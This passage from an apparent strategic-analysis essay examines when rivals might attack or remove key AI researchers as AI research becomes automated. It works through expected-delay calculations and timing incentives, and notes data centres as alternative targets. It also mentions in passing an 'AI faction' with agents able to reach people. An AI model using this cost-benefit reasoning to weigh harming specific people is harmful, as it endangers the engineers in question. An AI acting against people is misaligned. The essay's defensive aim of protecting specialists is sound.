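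Researchers could still be worth targeting after AI reaches these milestones. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers alone. An attacker, however, needs to compare the progress a faction makes using AI and people together with the progress it makes using AI alone. Suppose people alone make one unit of progress a month, AI alone makes four, and both together make six. The company would choose AI over people if it had to, but losing the people would still cut its progress by a third.

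It is also unclear how much each researcher's productivity adds to progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The staff may have overestimated the effect, or the newest model's contribution may not have shown up yet. Much of the pace may also depend on something besides their labour, such as chips for experiments. In that case, losing a researcher would slow progress less than the staff's estimates suggest.

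The upkeep stage could last much longer than the supervision stage. Suppose AI takes over all research in 2028. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, so on her forecast the upkeep stage would probably last at most about eight years. On Lee's median forecast, it would last almost fifty. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that the last step could be quick if the necessary abilities take several more years to develop, because by then earlier AI systems would already be running much of the industry. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots grew rapidly, even if they were not very good.

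### The incentive to strike early

A rival that expects an engineer to become replaceable might want to attack before that happens. But the engineer may become more valuable before then, which gives the rival a reason to wait.

Suppose losing a specialist would delay a faction by 5 days now, or by 8 days in three months if AI has not learned the task by then. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that AI learns it, an attack in three months is worth

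8 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.8 days,

so the rival does better to wait. If the monthly chance is 20 percent, the later attack is worth only about 4.1 days, and the rival does better to strike now. Faster automation therefore makes an early attack more attractive, and so does a mistaken belief that automation is fast. A forecast like the one in November could have that effect even if it turned out to be wrong.

This pressure is weaker if the rival can also attack the faction's hardware or networks, because a rival that misses the chance to remove the researchers can still destroy chips later.

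Waiting can also make an attack less risky for the rival. Once its research no longer needs people, it has less to fear from retaliation against its engineers. A rival that expects to automate its research soon might therefore postpone an attack, even if waiting reduces the attack's benefit. The two sides might also reach a deal during the delay.

A faction can reduce the incentive to attack its specialists by training deputies and recording what the specialists know. But if it announces a six-month project to make its last specialists replaceable, an undecided rival has a reason to attack before the project ends. Starting the work before anyone becomes irreplaceable would avoid this problem, and would also take less work because more people would still know how to do the job.

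### Not knowing who still matters

The calculations so far assume that the attacker knows who the specialists are. In the project with 100 engineers, an attacker who could not tell the 20 specialists from their colleagues would have a one-in-five chance of removing a specialist, so the expected delay from removing one person would fall from about 8 days to less than 2. A delay that short might not justify an attack.

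But the uncertainty puts the other 80 engineers in danger too. A well-informed attacker would have no reason to harm them, but one that can't tell which engineers matter might attack any of them, or a building where many of them work. The danger can also last into the upkeep stage. If an attacker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a specialist still matters, it expects to gain about two and a half days from an attack, even if AI has already learned the specialist's task and the real gain is zero.

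Outsiders could easily misjudge how far the automation of AI research has progressed. thezvi reports that one researcher had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR reported a doubling. Based on METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but the company had not yet published its own analysis.

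A rival without METR's access would know even less. Anthropic's redactions would make it harder for an attacker to identify the people who matter to its research, and to notice if automation had made them unimportant.

Information about individuals also goes out of date quickly. Within about two months, OpenAI's pretraining researchers went from crediting people with every central idea to giving Codex some of the credit. A rival that spent six months finding out who contributed most could end up with a list of people whose work AI had since learned to do.

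A faction that had automated its research would want its rivals to know that it no longer needed its engineers. But it would have the same reason to claim this if the engineers were still essential, so rivals would probably not believe it. It could prove the claim by sending its engineers on leave for several months while its models kept improving at the same pace. A faction that still needed its engineers would slow its own research by doing this, so the demonstration would be convincing. However, rivals would also learn from it that they should attack the data centres.

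### Rivals at different stages

Two factions are unlikely to automate their research at the same time. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that China was about seven months behind the leading American models. If two factions were seven months apart and progressed at the same speed, the leading faction's human researchers would become unnecessary seven months before the other's.

The danger would then shift from the leader's researchers to the follower's. Shortly before the leader automated its research, the follower would have its last chance to slow the leader down by removing its researchers. Afterwards, the follower would still depend on its own researchers, but it could retaliate effectively only against the leader's machines.

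The leader might see little point in starting a war to slow the follower. If it is already seven months ahead and progress is accelerating, a war could put its winning position at risk. The leader would have a stronger motive if the follower were catching up, or if the follower had less compute but a better training method that only a few people understood.

Theft could end the imbalance. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A follower with the weights and enough chips would no longer need its own researchers either. If it had too few chips, its researchers would keep some value because they could do work it lacked the compute to automate. A faction that expected its weights to be stolen would gain less from attacking the follower's researchers,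 since the stolen system could soon replace them.

### A transition too fast to act in

An attacker needs time to learn who matters, decide what to do and prepare. If this takes six months and the specialists are irreplaceable for only three, the attack will come too late. The earliest November estimate has the superhuman AI researcher arriving in February 2027, about three months after the forecast. The mid-2028 estimate would give an attacker about a year and a half.

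A rival could prepare in advance, but it would have to guess which tasks humans would still be doing at the end. OpenAI's figures suggest that this would be hard, since monitoring training runs was much easier to automate than some kinds of coding. But an AI faction might prepare much faster than a state, especially if it already had agents or machines that could reach people. A short supervision stage therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

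The transition may also be slower than the progress in AI's abilities suggests. In his August forecast, Halstead estimated how long it would take to go from an automated coder to AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all intellectual work. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months, in case some steps had to happen one after another. For example, a faction might have to wait for one long training run to finish before it could design the next. During those months, the people who could judge the result might still be hard to replace.

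Rapid automation would also make engineers harder to protect. A company needs time to find out which of its engineers are irreplaceable, arrange protection for them and train their deputies. If AI quickly takes over most of the work, an obscure programmer could become irreplaceable and then no longer be needed within a few months, before the company noticed either change. The company could avoid this by choosing deputies now for every task that AI does not yet do reliably, instead of waiting to see which tasks remain.

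A deliberate slowdown would lengthen the period in which a few people matter most. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed.

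A slowdown's effect on the engineers would depend on how their employers used the time. If a company did nothing, its specialists would remain irreplaceable for longer. But if it used a six-month pause to write down what they knew and cut a successor's training from six months to one, the delay from losing a specialist would fall from about 8 days to less than a day and a half. Rivals would then have much less reason to attack the specialists, even though AI was no closer to doing their work.
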